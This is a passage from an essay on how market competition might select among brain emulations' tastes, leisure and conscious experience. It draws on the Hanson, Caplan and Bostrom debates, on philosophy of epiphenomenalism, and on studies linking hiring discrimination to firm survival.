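Running slowly doesn't make a subjective hour cheaper either, but it can let an em live on her savings. Alexander imagines that a year at normal speed costs $100 and that a retired em has $10 in a bond that pays 1%. The 10 cents of interest she earns each year can run her indefinitely at a thousandth of normal speed, so she experiences about one week every 20 years. Hanson agrees that slow retirement would be very cheap, but he warns that a slow retiree can expect to live only as long as em civilization remains stable.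 If the em era lasted two years, Ines would have about 17 subjective hours of retirement to play at that speed.

### Tastes and the reservation wage

A private taste takes no time away from Ines's work, but it can affect how many copies of her exist if it changes her reservation wage. Running her for a day costs 24 units. Let $e$ be any extra spending that she insists on, and let $j$ be what the pleasure of a day's drafting is worth to her, which is negative if she dislikes the work. The lowest daily pay at which she will agree to a copy is

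$$w = 24 + e - j,$$

or 24 if the formula gives less, because she can't pay for her hardware with anything less.

If she insists on 3 units of luxuries and the drafting is worth 3 units to her, she asks for 24, the same as a lawyer with no luxuries and no feelings about the work. A lawyer who wants no luxuries but dislikes the work by 3 units asks for 27 and loses the job to either of them. Epstein and Kimball (2021), in *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work*, similarly use enjoyment to explain why people still work so much. Higher pay makes time off more affordable, but each hour off also means losing more earnings. If the first effect is stronger, working hours should fall as wages rise. In their theory, hours can stay about the same because work has become more pleasant.

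Enjoying the work stops lowering the pay a worker asks for once that pay has fallen to the cost of the worker's hardware. Suppose two lawyers want no luxuries, and drafting is worth 3 units a day to one and 6 to the other. Both ask for 24 units, the daily cost of their hardware, so employers can't use price to select the one who enjoys the work more. A commenter at Overcoming Bias used similar reasoning against the idea that docile workers would win by demanding less pay, arguing that if all emulated workers would rather exist at the market wage than not exist, they will all accept it, docile or not. Selection through pay demands should therefore be strongest at the beginning, when many candidates would still refuse a subsistence wage, and weaken as those who accept it make up more of the market.

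Some luxuries that are expensive for humans would cost an em very little. Bostrom imagines ems working in mountaintop palaces or on lagoon beaches, because virtual scenery can be fairly cheap. If the sea and the mountains cost the same to display, Ines's preference for the sea doesn't affect her reservation wage. Companions would cost more. Hanson thinks that filling virtual worlds with intelligent characters would usually be too expensive, and a character with a humanlike mind might need as much hardware as a worker. If it did, a two-hour dinner with three companions who exist only to entertain Ines would cost 6 units, on top of the 2 for running her.

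Even a free view takes up working time if Ines keeps looking at it. Hanson expects virtual offices to avoid scenery that is too distracting. If she watches the waves for 30 seconds in every hour, she needs about 0.8% more running time to finish the same contracts, which is eight times the cost of the vacation that a thousand copies share.

| What the em wants | Extra running time for the same work |
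|---|---|
| A sea view instead of a mountain view | None |
| A vacation for one original per thousand working copies | 0.1% |
| A view that distracts her for 30 seconds an hour | 0.8% |
| Two of her 12 working hours at the cello | 20% |
| Four hours of leisure a day instead of four more hours of work | 33% |
| To keep running, when a spur could do the job | 100% to 200% |

These figures assume that the vacation, the music and the leisure do not improve her work. If playing the cello made each of her ten remaining hours 20% more productive, it would cost her nothing.

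### Love, wandering thoughts and robot-like people

In 2016, Alexander, Hanson and Caplan disagreed about how much of a human personality helps people work. Hanson's book had suggested that ems might suppress their sexuality with mental adjustments similar to castration, perhaps with an on-off switch, because sex takes time and attention and ems don't need it to reproduce. Alexander expected this to happen almost as soon as the em era began.

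Alexander expected employers to give emulated workers something like stimulant drugs. Side effects would matter little to workers without bodies, and an employer could apply the drug to a single part of the brain and restore any damaged worker from a backup. Alexander mentioned a song by Zack Davis about an emulated worker who drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy on the job. He thought an employer would simply increase that worker's dose. If employers also controlled the reward centers of their workers' brains, the workers might never want to think about anything except their task. Alexander wondered what it would mean for such workers to be conscious.

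Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander had too little respect for the functions of human behavior. Breaks make people more productive, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. People whose minds wander neglect the current task but may notice a hidden problem or opportunity. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help to form and maintain. Hanson's example was Alexander, who had a full-time job as a psychiatrist and still wrote long essays. Hanson thought many copies of him would be in demand in an em economy, pretty much as he was.

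This is reasonable evidence about whom to scan, but weaker evidence about which traits to keep afterward. Productive people fall in love and daydream, but so does nearly everyone else, and nobody has been able to turn these things off and measure the result. With ems, an employer could test this by giving the same contracts to an ordinary copy of Ines and to one whose thoughts never wander. If the ordinary copy's thoughts wander a tenth of the time, the wandering has to make the rest of her time about 11% more productive to make up for the lost time. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that companies would have a strong incentive to look for such savings, since an em who did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry.

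Even if Hanson is right, his argument applies only to love that is useful. Love might survive in a marriage that helps two colleagues work well together, but a longing for someone outside the firm could be lost. Hanson offered no long-term assurances. He accepts in his book that ems could have weaker inclinations toward art, sex and parenting, though he thinks they are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely.

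Caplan expected employers to scan only "robot-like" people, in which case most of this trouble would never arise. He wrote at Econlib that it was silly to discuss ems' love lives, and he also expected ems to be slaves. He argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them into obedience (Econlib, 2016). In another post, he proposed that employers make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives and see how much they can accomplish (Econlib, 2016). The results would set the standard for every other copy.

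Hanson had objected that threats of pain work only for the most routine and physical jobs. Caplan answered at Econlib that most research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, he argued, and fear drove them to build a bomb quickly. He added that slave owners used rewards as well as threats partly because they couldn't tell how much each slave was able to do, but that owners of ems would know this about their workers.

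Hanson wrote in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he and Caplan both expected employers to seek the most output per subjective minute. They disagreed about which workers would provide it. Hanson said the most productive people he knew were not remotely robot-like, and he asked Caplan to name any who were. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, Caplan had checked five random pages of *The Age of Em* and concluded that about 80% of the book was wrong. Hanson counted disagreements on 12 of the 19 claims he thought Caplan had properly evaluated, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's assumption that ems would be robot-like.

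Hanson gave several reasons to doubt that assumption. *My Caplan Turing Test* argues that docility would be worth so much only if ems rebelled often and at great cost, and that it doesn't suit work that requires creativity, careful thought or initiative. *The Future of Slavery* reports that psychologists treat docility as part of passivity, which tends to accompany neuroticism and agreeableness. Agreeable people are more productive in most jobs and neurotic people less so, so the overall effect is unclear. The best candidates might also refuse to be scanned. *Caplan Debate Status* notes that the first scans would destroy the brain, so people would have to trust their future employers with their lives. *Imagine A Mars Boom* compares them to workers deciding whether to move to a booming Mars colony, and argues that the prospect of slavery there would put off the most talented volunteers.

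Low wages also leave slave owners little to gain. An owner keeps the difference between what a worker earns and what it costs to run her, which is hardly anything at subsistence. He could still gain by taking away her leisure. If Ines works ten hours a day and plays the cello for two, an owner who forbids the cello gets 20% more work from the same hardware, but he has to pay to make her obey. A volunteer who doesn't want to play would work the same twelve hours without being forced. Caplan's docile slave and Hanson's willing workaholic would therefore cost about the same, and either could displace Ines.

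Caplan's account seems more plausible for routine work that an employer can easily measure, and Hanson's for work that depends on judgment. Caplan and Hanson both expect employers to avoid workers who take up extra time or cause trouble, but neither gives employers a reason to reject a humble workaholic because she hums Bach while drafting.

### Taxes and subsidies

All of these costs depend on the rules ems compete under. Bostrom argued that a society's laws and institutions partly determine which kinds of people are "fit", and that the society could change them to favor people who play. He preferred taxes and subsidies to a ban. In his example, a government taxes uploads who outsource their mental functions and subsidizes minds that do not. Outsourcing would continue where it was most valuable, and the tax could be set high enough for the other minds to thrive.

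The same approach could protect Ines's cello playing. She needs 2.4 units for each hour of work, while her rival works 12 hours and needs 2. With a subsidy of 4 units a day, she would have to earn only 20 units in her ten hours of work, which matches her rival's 2 units an hour. The subsidy is twice the hardware cost of the two hours she plays, because each hour of work also has to pay for an hour when she isn't working. If half of all lawyers were like her, a tax of about 0.18 units on every hour of work would fund the subsidy, and contracts would cost about 9% more. To compete with spurs, which need only 1 unit an hour, Ines would need a subsidy covering 14 of her 24 units.

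Hanson's 1994 essay recommended taxing uploads and copies, rather than banning them, to compensate people who lost their wages. If every em paid the same daily tax, though, Ines would still need 20% more per hour than her rival. A tax changes their relative costs only if it distinguishes between hours of work and hours of play, or between kinds of people. Bostrom suggested separate tax codes for agents who keep their hobbies and consciousness and for those who don't.

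People who care about play could also pay for it themselves, but Bostrom doubted that this would be enough. Theft and drifting values are dangers, and more productive agents might get laws passed in their own favor. And if a million people all want there to be musicians in the distant future, each can hope the others will pay.

A single country would struggle to sustain such a subsidy. If its contracts cost 9% more than its neighbor's, clients will go to the neighbor, whose economy will grow faster. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. Because a singleton has no outside competitors, it could give up some output indefinitely to keep its cellists.

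## Whether selection can act on inner experience

An official who subsidizes cello playing can check whether Ines is playing, but neither he nor her clients can check whether it feels like anything to her. Suppose one version of Ines is absorbed while she drafts and another feels nothing, but both write the same contracts at the same cost. Investors have no reason to copy one more often than the other. Unless experience accompanies something else that affects growth, its covariance with growth is zero, and selection neither favors nor removes it.

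Zack Robinson, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, make the same point about animals. If two animals forage identically but their brains use different algorithms, natural selection can't favor either animal unless one algorithm uses more energy. Selection could therefore act on experience if experience changes what people do, or if producing it uses resources that a rival could save. Philosophers have argued for about 150 years over whether experience changes what people do.

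### The steam whistle and the polar bear

Epiphenomenalism is the view that events in the brain cause experiences, but experiences have no effect on anything physical. In 1874, the biologist Thomas Huxley compared experiences to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine powers but which does not help move the train. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name comes from medicine, where an "epiphenomenon" was a symptom that accompanied a disease without contributing to it.

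When you touch a hot stove, the pain may not be what makes you pull your hand away, even though it seems obvious that it is. An event in the brain could produce both the pain and the movement. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, used a Western to show how such appearances can mislead. Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen and then John Wayne's head jerks back, but the image of the fist doesn't move the image of the head, because the film and the projector produce both.

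The psychologist William James thought that evolution counted against Huxley's view. Klein (2019) quotes and defends his 1890 argument in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*. Things that harm us, such as burns, hunger and suffocation, usually feel bad, and things that help us, such as food and rest, usually feel good. If feelings affect behavior, natural selection can explain this match. In James's example, an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within four or five minutes. If feelings do nothing, the match would be a coincidence, because an animal that found breathing agonizing and burns delightful could leave as many descendants as any other, provided its brain made it breathe and avoid fire.

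Jackson answered that selection also produces useless by-products. A polar bear's thick coat is heavy and slows the bear down, but it evolved because a warm coat has to be heavy and the warmth helped the bear more than the weight hurt it. Experience could similarly be a by-product of brain processes that help animals survive.

The by-product explanation shows how a useless trait could exist, but not why the match that James described occurs. We know why a thick coat is heavy, but not why the process that pulls a hand out of a fire should feel bad rather than good. Klein points out that James knew about by-products and thought the fear of heights was one, because it varies so much between people and seems to do more harm than good. But virtually everyone finds passing a gallstone worse than having chapped lips, and worse basic pains generally go with greater threats to the body. Klein argues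 that biologists would ordinarily take a pattern this complex and precise as evidence of selection.

William Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, calls the argument formidable, although it doesn't persuade him to reject epiphenomenalism. Epiphenomenalists have to explain why what feels bad tends to be harmful, and what feels good beneficial, or show that their opponents can't explain it either. Corabi (2014), in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, says that his own criticism decisively refutes arguments of this kind. Robinson thinks Corabi complicates James's evidence unnecessarily, but he accepts one of Corabi's main points. Animals for whom burns felt pleasant and pleasure caused flight would survive as well as we do. Natural selection therefore can't explain why burns hurt unless we already assume that pain makes animals flee, and selection didn't create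 that connection.

Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, extends this objection to physicalism, the view that experiences are themselves physical. A physicalist can say that pain is the brain state that causes avoidance, but physicalism alone doesn't predict which brain state is pain. An epiphenomenalist can just as easily add a law that the brain state that causes avoidance also produces pain. Both then predict that pain goes with avoidance, but only by assuming what they needed to explain.

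Mørch's own solution is that pain causes avoidance because of how it feels. She imagines Maya, a woman who has never felt pain and doesn't know what it makes people do. Maya is cured and then steps on a nail. Mørch argues that Maya would know immediately, from this one experience, that the feeling will make her try to avoid it. If Mørch is right, no animal could enjoy burns and still flee from them, at least if its pleasure affects behavior through how it feels. James's explanation would then work after all.

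Given Corabi's objection, I think James's argument raises a puzzle for epiphenomenalism but doesn't refute it. The objection still gives no positive reason to accept epiphenomenalism. Jackson had a separate reason, the example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has only ever seen black and white. He thought she would learn something new when she first saw red, so the physical facts must leave something out. He later concluded in *Postscript on Qualia* that this argument fails.

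### What experience might depend on

James and Jackson disagree about brains that evolution produced. In an em economy, engineers might eventually redesign those brains, and what happens to experience would depend on what produces it. Experience could consist in certain functions that the brain performs, be a by-product of a certain structure, or depend on a separate process that uses computing power and that engineers could remove.

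While firms can only copy whole brains, these possibilities have similar consequences. Technicians who can't leave out Ines's sense of humor also can't leave out whatever makes Bach sound beautiful to her. Selection could still change how vivid the average em's experience is, if people with vivid experiences were better or worse lawyers, but it couldn't remove the experience from any particular lawyer.

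In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) gives an argument for the functional view. Suppose engineers replace Ines's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbors exactly as the original neuron did, until her whole brain is silicon. Her behavior never changes. If the silicon brain feels nothing, her experience must have disappeared during the replacement. It would be strange if a single chip had switched it off. If it faded gradually, Ines would at some stage barely hear the music but sincerely insist that it was as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds it very implausible that someone who is thinking clearly could be so wrong about her own experience. He concludes that functional organization fully determines experience, though he thinks experience is something more than that organization.

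In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen notes that the argument's conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because the laws of nature might prevent any material other than brain tissue from having the required organization. Mogensen also offers a way to reject the argument. This objection relies on a particular assumption about the holistic structure of the brain activity behind experience, which Mogensen considers the objection's greatest weakness.

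Even if Chalmers is right, he has shown only that experience survives a replacement that does exactly what the original did. His argument doesn't cover a module with a different internal organization, and an employer who wants cheaper contracts may prefer one that produces the same clauses in fewer steps. Any rival capable of replacing Ines might have experience too if it comes with broad abilities such as planning and weighing reasons, but the cheapest contract drafter might feel nothing if experience depends on fine details of how human brains work.

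Chance plays a larger role in the by-product view. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* suggests that a large enough number of tightly coupled processing devices might, as a matter of natural law, give rise to experience that adds nothing to their processing power. Its example is an animal whose horns help it survive, though their white color attracts predators. If horns can only be white, the color will last as long as the benefit of having horns outweighs the danger, but if other colors are possible, selection will eventually favor them.

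Copying whole brains provides no alternative to the structure that produces experience, but replacement parts can. If a cheaper part lacks that structure, competition will favor it even if nobody intends to remove experience. If the new part costs the same, selection will not favor either version, and conscious and unconscious workers could coexist. Experience could also depend on a structure found only in living tissue. The first brain emulation (em) would then feel nothing, because scanning would have ended experience before competition began.

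Suppose that experience depends on a separate process that uses 1% of Ines's computing power and has no effect on her work. An engineer might notice that nothing else in her mind uses the process's output and delete it as unused code, without knowing that it produced her feelings. If the process had no effect on anything she said, she would still say that she enjoyed Bach after it was deleted.

Lawyers who kept the process would cost slightly more to run, so they would lose market share, like any other group with a small disadvantage. If the cheapest lawyer got every order, they could lose it almost at once.

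We have some reason to doubt that such a process exists. Brains use a lot of energy, and evolution should have removed an energy-intensive process that did nothing. It might have failed to do so because every available mutation that removed the process also damaged something useful. Engineers who could edit an em directly wouldn't face that restriction. Alternatively, the process might do something useful that we haven't identified, in which case deleting it would make Ines a worse lawyer.

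| What produces experience | If firms copy whole brains | If engineers can replace parts |
|---|---|---|
| Certain functions | Every faithful copy has it | It lasts if the cheapest workers still perform those functions |
| A structure that produces it as a by-product | Copies have it if the emulation reproduces the structure | It disappears if a cheaper structure does the same work |
| A separate process that uses computing power | Copies have it and pay for it | Competition favors removing the process if it does nothing useful |

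### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom described how replacement might happen without anyone intending to end experience. In his scenario, uploads first make many copies of themselves. Neuroscientists then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. These modules may need training before they can communicate. Those that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which encourages other modules to adopt it. Some specialize in translating between standards.

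An upload in this economy might first rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts, then a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans her goals and manages her assets better than she could. Each step makes sense by itself. If Ines did this, her clients would get contracts at least as good as before, and they might not notice when she stopped contributing to them.

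Some uploads would rather do their own thinking than outsource it. Bostrom compares them to people who enjoy growing their own vegetables or knitting their own cardigans. This is inefficient, so uploads that outsource outcompete them. Eventually there might be no work left for which a humanlike mind is the best tool. The economy would then consist of single modules, vast colonies of modules, and systems as complex as a human mind but built very differently.

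Bostrom then asked whether any of these would matter morally. We don't usually think a corporation is conscious in addition to the people who work there, and we don't think a surgeon harms anyone by removing a diseased module from a brain when the operation helps the patient. If the new systems are like corporations without employees, or like modules outside a brain, the economy could be richer and more intricate than ours with nobody to benefit. Bostrom called this an "uninhabited society". He objected to it because its machines wouldn't be conscious, though he thought a conscious machine would matter as much as a conscious person.

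The scenario depends on outsourcing being cheaper than keeping a mind together. Bostrom acknowledged that it might not be. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module. The most efficient unit could then be about the size of a human mind. But he saw no strong reason to expect this. Human minds may be efficient only because neurons impose limits that computers don't. Nobody can copy part of a living brain at will or connect it directly to part of another.

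Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, illustrates what can happen when such limits disappear. In 1967, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself. He repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make protein coats, so strands that lost the instructions for them could copy themselves faster. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. Sotala fears that technology will make many human characteristics similarly unnecessary.

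The experiment shows how quickly selection can remove something that uses resources and serves no purpose. But Spiegelman's RNA had only one task, while a law firm needs workers who can deal with unfamiliar clients and problems. Hanson and his critics disagree about how much of a lawyer's mind is useless for that work.

Even if outsourcing is cheaper, the society is uninhabited only if the cheaper systems feel nothing. Bostrom's description makes it imaginable that they feel nothing, but doesn't establish it. On the functional view, a colony of modules that remembers, plans and reflects on its own reasoning might be conscious, and the future would then have inhabitants, though not ones much like us. The same modules could give rise to experience when connected in one way but not in another, so checking each module separately wouldn't show whether the colony is conscious.

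The colony's statements about itself wouldn't settle the question either. Jackson uses a comparison to explain how an epiphenomenalist can know that other people have feelings. If *The Times* reports that Spurs won a football match, you can infer that *The Telegraph* reported it too, even though neither newspaper copied the other, because the match caused both reports. Similarly, a person's groan is evidence of something in her brain, and that is evidence of pain. A whole-brain emulation of Ines would groan because of internal processes like hers. A language module that had learned to write about pain might produce the same words for a completely different reason, which would make them much weaker evidence of pain.

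Outsourcing might also stop before experience disappears, because experience might accompany abilities that are harder to replace than arithmetic. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* discusses people having complex partial seizures, who seem to lose consciousness but can sometimes still drive or play the piano. They appear unable to make important decisions or form new plans. If those abilities require consciousness, an economy that needed them might keep some conscious workers, at least until engineers found another way to do the same things. But a seizure might disrupt consciousness and planning separately, in which case these cases are weak evidence that planning requires consciousness.

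### Workers who think only about work

Scott Alexander worried that experience could be lost even if no modules were replaced. In his Slate Star Codex review, he wrote that he wasn't sure what it would mean for ems to be conscious if their employers had drugged them into thinking only about their current task, because "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". He saw almost no interesting difference between such ems and an "Ascended Economy" in which companies run by algorithms trade with one another and no human workers, investors or customers remain.

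Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that Alexander seemed unable to see people focused on their work as conscious or morally valuable. He wrote that many of the people we most admire are workaholics, and that we don't usually think their lives have value only during their brief leisure hours. He also argued that the parts of the human mind exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it would make more sense for employers to repair and repurpose them than to discard most of them and start again. He couldn't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era.

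Hanson is right that concentration isn't evidence of unconsciousness. A surgeon may think about nothing but an operation for three hours and remember it vividly afterward. A stimulant that stopped Ines's thoughts from wandering would probably narrow her experience, but it would leave most of her brain working as before. None of the three views of experience implies that she would feel nothing. Alexander's doubts seem stronger on the separate question of whether a life spent entirely on indemnity clauses would be a good one.

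Hanson's point about repurposing is less reassuring over a longer period. A module that helped our ancestors may be the best one available while engineers can make only small changes to a brain, but a substitute may be cheaper once they can build one. Hanson limited his claim to the early em era, and the outsourcing Bostrom describes would become possible only later.

### When an inner life is hard to fake

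Most of these arguments treat experience as something competition might tolerate or remove. In *Why Are We Conscious?*, the economists Bidner and Francois (2025) propose a way for competition to favor it. In their model, experience never makes anyone more productive but helps people find trustworthy partners.

People in the model work in pairs, and each is either a cooperator or a defector. Everyone prefers to work with a cooperator. People also differ in how many kinds of experience they can have. They choose partners by describing their inner lives to each other, and cooperators have different inner lives from defectors. For example, cheating someone might feel different to a cooperator. A defector can pretend to be a cooperator, but he has to learn what a cooperator's inner life is like, and a richer inner life takes more effort to imitate. Having a richer inner life also uses energy.

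Suppose two cooperators paired together earn 4 each, and two defectors paired together earn 2 each. A defector paired with a cooperator earns 7, and the cooperator earns 1. If nobody has any experience, cooperators can't find each other and they die out, so everyone then earns 2.

Suppose the simplest inner life costs 0.5 in energy and takes a defector 2.4 to imitate. When 70% of the people with this kind of inner life are cooperators, a cooperator earns 3.1 on average. A defector who pretends to be one earns 5.5, or 3.1 after paying for the imitation. Neither type grows faster than the other, so the mixture is stable. After the energy cost, everyone in it has 2.6, which is more than the 2 earned by people with no experience. Experience therefore spreads, and richer experience can spread further:

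| Level of experience | Cost to imitate | Energy cost | Share of cooperators | Earnings after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 70% | 2.60 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 85% | 2.95 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 100% | 3.30 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 100% | 3.20 |

Evolution stops at level 3 in this example. Everyone already has a cooperative partner, so a richer inner life would use more energy without helping anyone find a better partner. Bidner and Francois prove that evolution always stops at some level, even if richer experience uses no extra energy. They also prove that this level can be arbitrarily high, depending on how much energy each level uses.

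The model produces experience richer than level 1 only under fairly special conditions. Defectors must gain more than cooperators from having a cooperative partner (5 versus 3 in the example). Otherwise, either cooperators or defectors die out among people at level 1, and there is no sorting left for richer experience to improve. Imitating the simplest inner life must also reduce the payoff by an amount between 2 and 3 in the example. If the reduction were 1.8, only 40% would be cooperators, and people with experience would end up with 1.7, less than those without it. If it were 3 or more, defectors would disappear at level 1, and experience would never become richer.

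Experience must also be private for selection to preserve it. If people could observe each other's inner lives directly, they would know who was a cooperator. Bidner and Francois argue that costly experience would then bring no advantage, and selection would remove it.

I think the weakest part of the model is the link between having an experience and describing it. Bidner and Francois assume that a conscious cooperator can report her inner life at no extra cost because she has one. But the brain state that produces her experience might also be enough to produce the report. A cooperator with the same brain state but no feelings would then be just as hard to imitate, and the model would explain why people have complicated internal states that are hard to fake, but not why those states feel like anything.

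Ems would probably not meet the model's conditions for long anyway. An employer who can read part of Ines's mind, or check what a thousand earlier copies of her did, doesn't need to ask what cheating feels like to her. Imitation would also become easy, because a defector who learned to describe a cooperator's inner life would pass the skill on to all his copies. Experience would no longer help honest ems find each other. Ems would still have experience as long as firms copied whole brains, but an engineer who found a cheaper brain without it would have one less reason to keep the original.

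## What happens to firms and workers who pay for their tastes

There are no ems to observe, so the closest evidence on how competition affects a value that costs its holder money comes from human employers. Prejudice in hiring is the best-measured case. In Becker's model, an employer who turns away good workers out of prejudice earns less than his rivals, and researchers have checked whether such employers actually go out of business.

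### New York employers who turned away black applicants

In 2004, teams of three young men applied in person for jobs at 170 businesses in New York City. Each team had a black, a white and a Latino member of similar age, appearance and manner, whose fictitious résumés listed the same education and experience. White applicants got a callback or a job offer in 31% of cases, Latinos in 25% and black applicants in 15%.

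Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, found 139 of the same employers in a commercial database for 2004 and counted those missing from it by 2010 as closed. Of the 33 that had discriminated against the black applicant, 36% had closed, compared with 17% of the other 106.

These percentages correspond to 12 closures in one group and 18 in the other. If two of the 12 had stayed open, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The period also included the 2008 financial crisis, which Pager expected to be especially hard on inefficient businesses. If so, the difference might be smaller in ordinary years.

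Small businesses fail more often than large ones, so if they also discriminate more, size could explain the result. Pager controlled for number of employees, sales and industry. The odds of closing were 2.8 times as high for employers that discriminated as for those that did not, and 2.9 times as high after she added all three controls.

Pager could not control for the quality of management. Employers often told interviewers that they hired on a "gut feeling", and an owner who hires this way may choose investments the same way. Pager concluded that discrimination reliably predicts business failure but may not cause it. In terms of the Price equation, discrimination and survival are correlated, but this doesn't establish that selection acts on prejudice itself.

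Even if discrimination caused the whole difference, selection would be slow. Pager's figures imply that about 7% of the discriminating employers closed each year, compared with 3% of the others. At those rates, and with no new businesses opening, the ratio of discriminating employers to the rest would halve in about 16 years.

Selection can also act through differences in growth among firms that stay open. Pager describes a 2002 study by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske, which found that American manufacturing plants that employed more women were more profitable. This makes sense if prejudiced rivals were passing up cheaper workers. But plant growth and changes of ownership over the next five years didn't fit this pattern. Pager thought five years might be too short for market pressure to have an effect.

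### Austrian start-ups that hired few women

Weber and Zulehner (2010), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, studied 29,935 firms that opened in Austria between 1978 and 2003. They judged each employer's taste by the share of women on the staff about a year after opening, relative to the industry average. Women working full-time earned about 22% less than men in 2003–2005, and 12% less after adjusting for qualifications and type of job. An owner who avoided hiring women therefore probably paid extra to do so.

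The quarter of firms with the lowest shares of women closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a median share, a large difference given that the median firm lasted 6.25 years. Firms with the highest shares did no better than those with a median share. This pattern fits the earlier hiring example, in which a mild distaste cost an owner almost nothing and a strong one cost him a lot.

A small firm can end up with few women by chance. If an owner hires five people without regard to sex from a pool that is half women, the chance that at most one will be a woman is 19%. If he hires 20, the chance that at most four will be women is only 0.6%. The share of women is therefore better evidence of prejudice in larger firms, and Weber and Zulehner found a stronger relationship between that share and survival among firms with at least 10 or 15 employees.

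They also considered whether something else, such as outdated technology, might lead firms both to hire men and to fail. To check, they used differences across industries and regions in how many women were being hired. Firms that hired mostly men because few women were available also seemed to close sooner, although some of these estimates are imprecise. If this result is right, an unprejudiced owner who hires the same people as a prejudiced one runs a similar risk, as one would expect from Alchian's argument.

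As in New York, though, good management could explain part of the difference. Weber and Zulehner acknowledge that able managers may be less prejudiced and also better at making other decisions.

### Changed conduct and unchanged tastes

Among Austrian firms that survived for at least five years, those that started with the smallest share of women increased that share the most. Some of this increase would probably have happened anyway, because a firm that had few women by chance would tend to move toward the average as its staff changed. Weber and Zulehner think owners learned what their hiring policies cost and changed them.

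An owner can learn that women are as productive as men without becoming any less prejudiced. Suppose a man costs €100 a day and an equally productive woman costs €88. The owner would give up €8 a day to avoid employing a woman, and he wrongly believes that she would produce €10 less. Hiring her would save €12, but he counts €18 against it, so he hires the man. After a few years, he learns from his accounts that women produce just as much. He now counts only €8 against the €12 saving, so he hires women, although he dislikes it as much as before.

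In that case, competition has changed his behavior but not his taste. He is like a copy of Ines who still loves the cello but gets no time to play. He would go back to hiring men if the wage gap fell below €8, just as she would play again if she were given time.

In Weber and Zulehner's model, the most prejudiced owners tend to fail, but the wage gap persists because new firms come from a population whose mix of tastes never changes, so equally prejudiced owners keep arriving. Exact copying could prevent this among ems, unless employers kept scanning new people. In the published version of the study, Weber and Zulehner (2014) also report that prejudiced firms disappear faster when there is more competition within an industry.

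*Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) separates closures from changes in conduct more directly. It followed 4,170 American car dealers who sold one manufacturer's cars between 2017 and 2019. Each year, a dealer could choose between two bonus contracts. One charged a higher fee and paid larger bonuses, which suited dealers with high sales. In 20% of cases, the dealer's choice turned out to be less profitable than an alternative, by an average of $18,453 a year.

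Dealers facing more local competition made fewer of these mistakes. The result was much the same when Huffman and colleagues looked only at dealers who stayed in the sample for all three years, so closures can't explain it. The dealers seem to have given their decisions more attention. Even in the most competitive quarter of cases, 17% of choices were mistakes.

Most of this evidence concerns errors, not tastes, although a few of the apparent errors may have been tastes. For example, a dealer who disliked risk could reasonably have preferred the contract with the lower fee. Three years is also too short to observe much selection through closures. But the study shows that competition can change firms' behavior without changing which firms exist, so a decline in discrimination is not by itself evidence that prejudiced owners have disappeared.

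### Large companies that still discriminate

Some companies discriminate and remain among the largest in the country. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. They randomly assigned distinctively black or white names to the applications. They applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, so they could distinguish the company's general practice from one manager's habits.

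Kline and colleagues found that employers contacted about 25% of applicants with white names and 23% of those with black names. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for 46% of the contacts that black applicants lost, and the least discriminatory fifth for under 5%. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against black applicants, using a method expected to wrongly flag only one of them.

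The gaps also persisted. Estimates from the first three rounds of applications correlated at about 0.7 with the companies' underlying gaps in the last two. These companies' hiring practices were stable enough for selection to act on them, as Winter's argument requires, but the companies were still in business.

All 108 companies were successful enough to be on the list, so the experiment can't show how many prejudiced competitors had already failed. Companies with larger racial gaps made less profit per employee, as Becker's model predicts, though their sales weren't significantly different. Poor management is again a possible explanation. Racial gaps were much smaller at companies where a few central offices contacted applicants, perhaps because those companies relied on rules rather than individual managers' judgment.

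Such companies may survive partly because discrimination costs them little when they have many good applicants. Suppose 20 people apply for a job, and their ability is spread evenly between 0 and 100. On average, the best of them scores 95.2. If a manager throws out two applications because of the names on them, the best of the remaining 18 scores 94.7 on average. The company loses only half a point, even though the rejected applicants may miss out on a job. The loss is much larger when applicants are scarce. If only three people apply and the manager throws out one application, the best applicant's average score falls from 75 to 66.7.

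If an em employer refused to hire Ines because she loved Bach, the cost to him would depend on how much better or cheaper she was than the next-best lawyer. If a close substitute were available, his prejudice would cost him almost nothing, so market selection would have almost nothing to act on.

### Employers with power over workers

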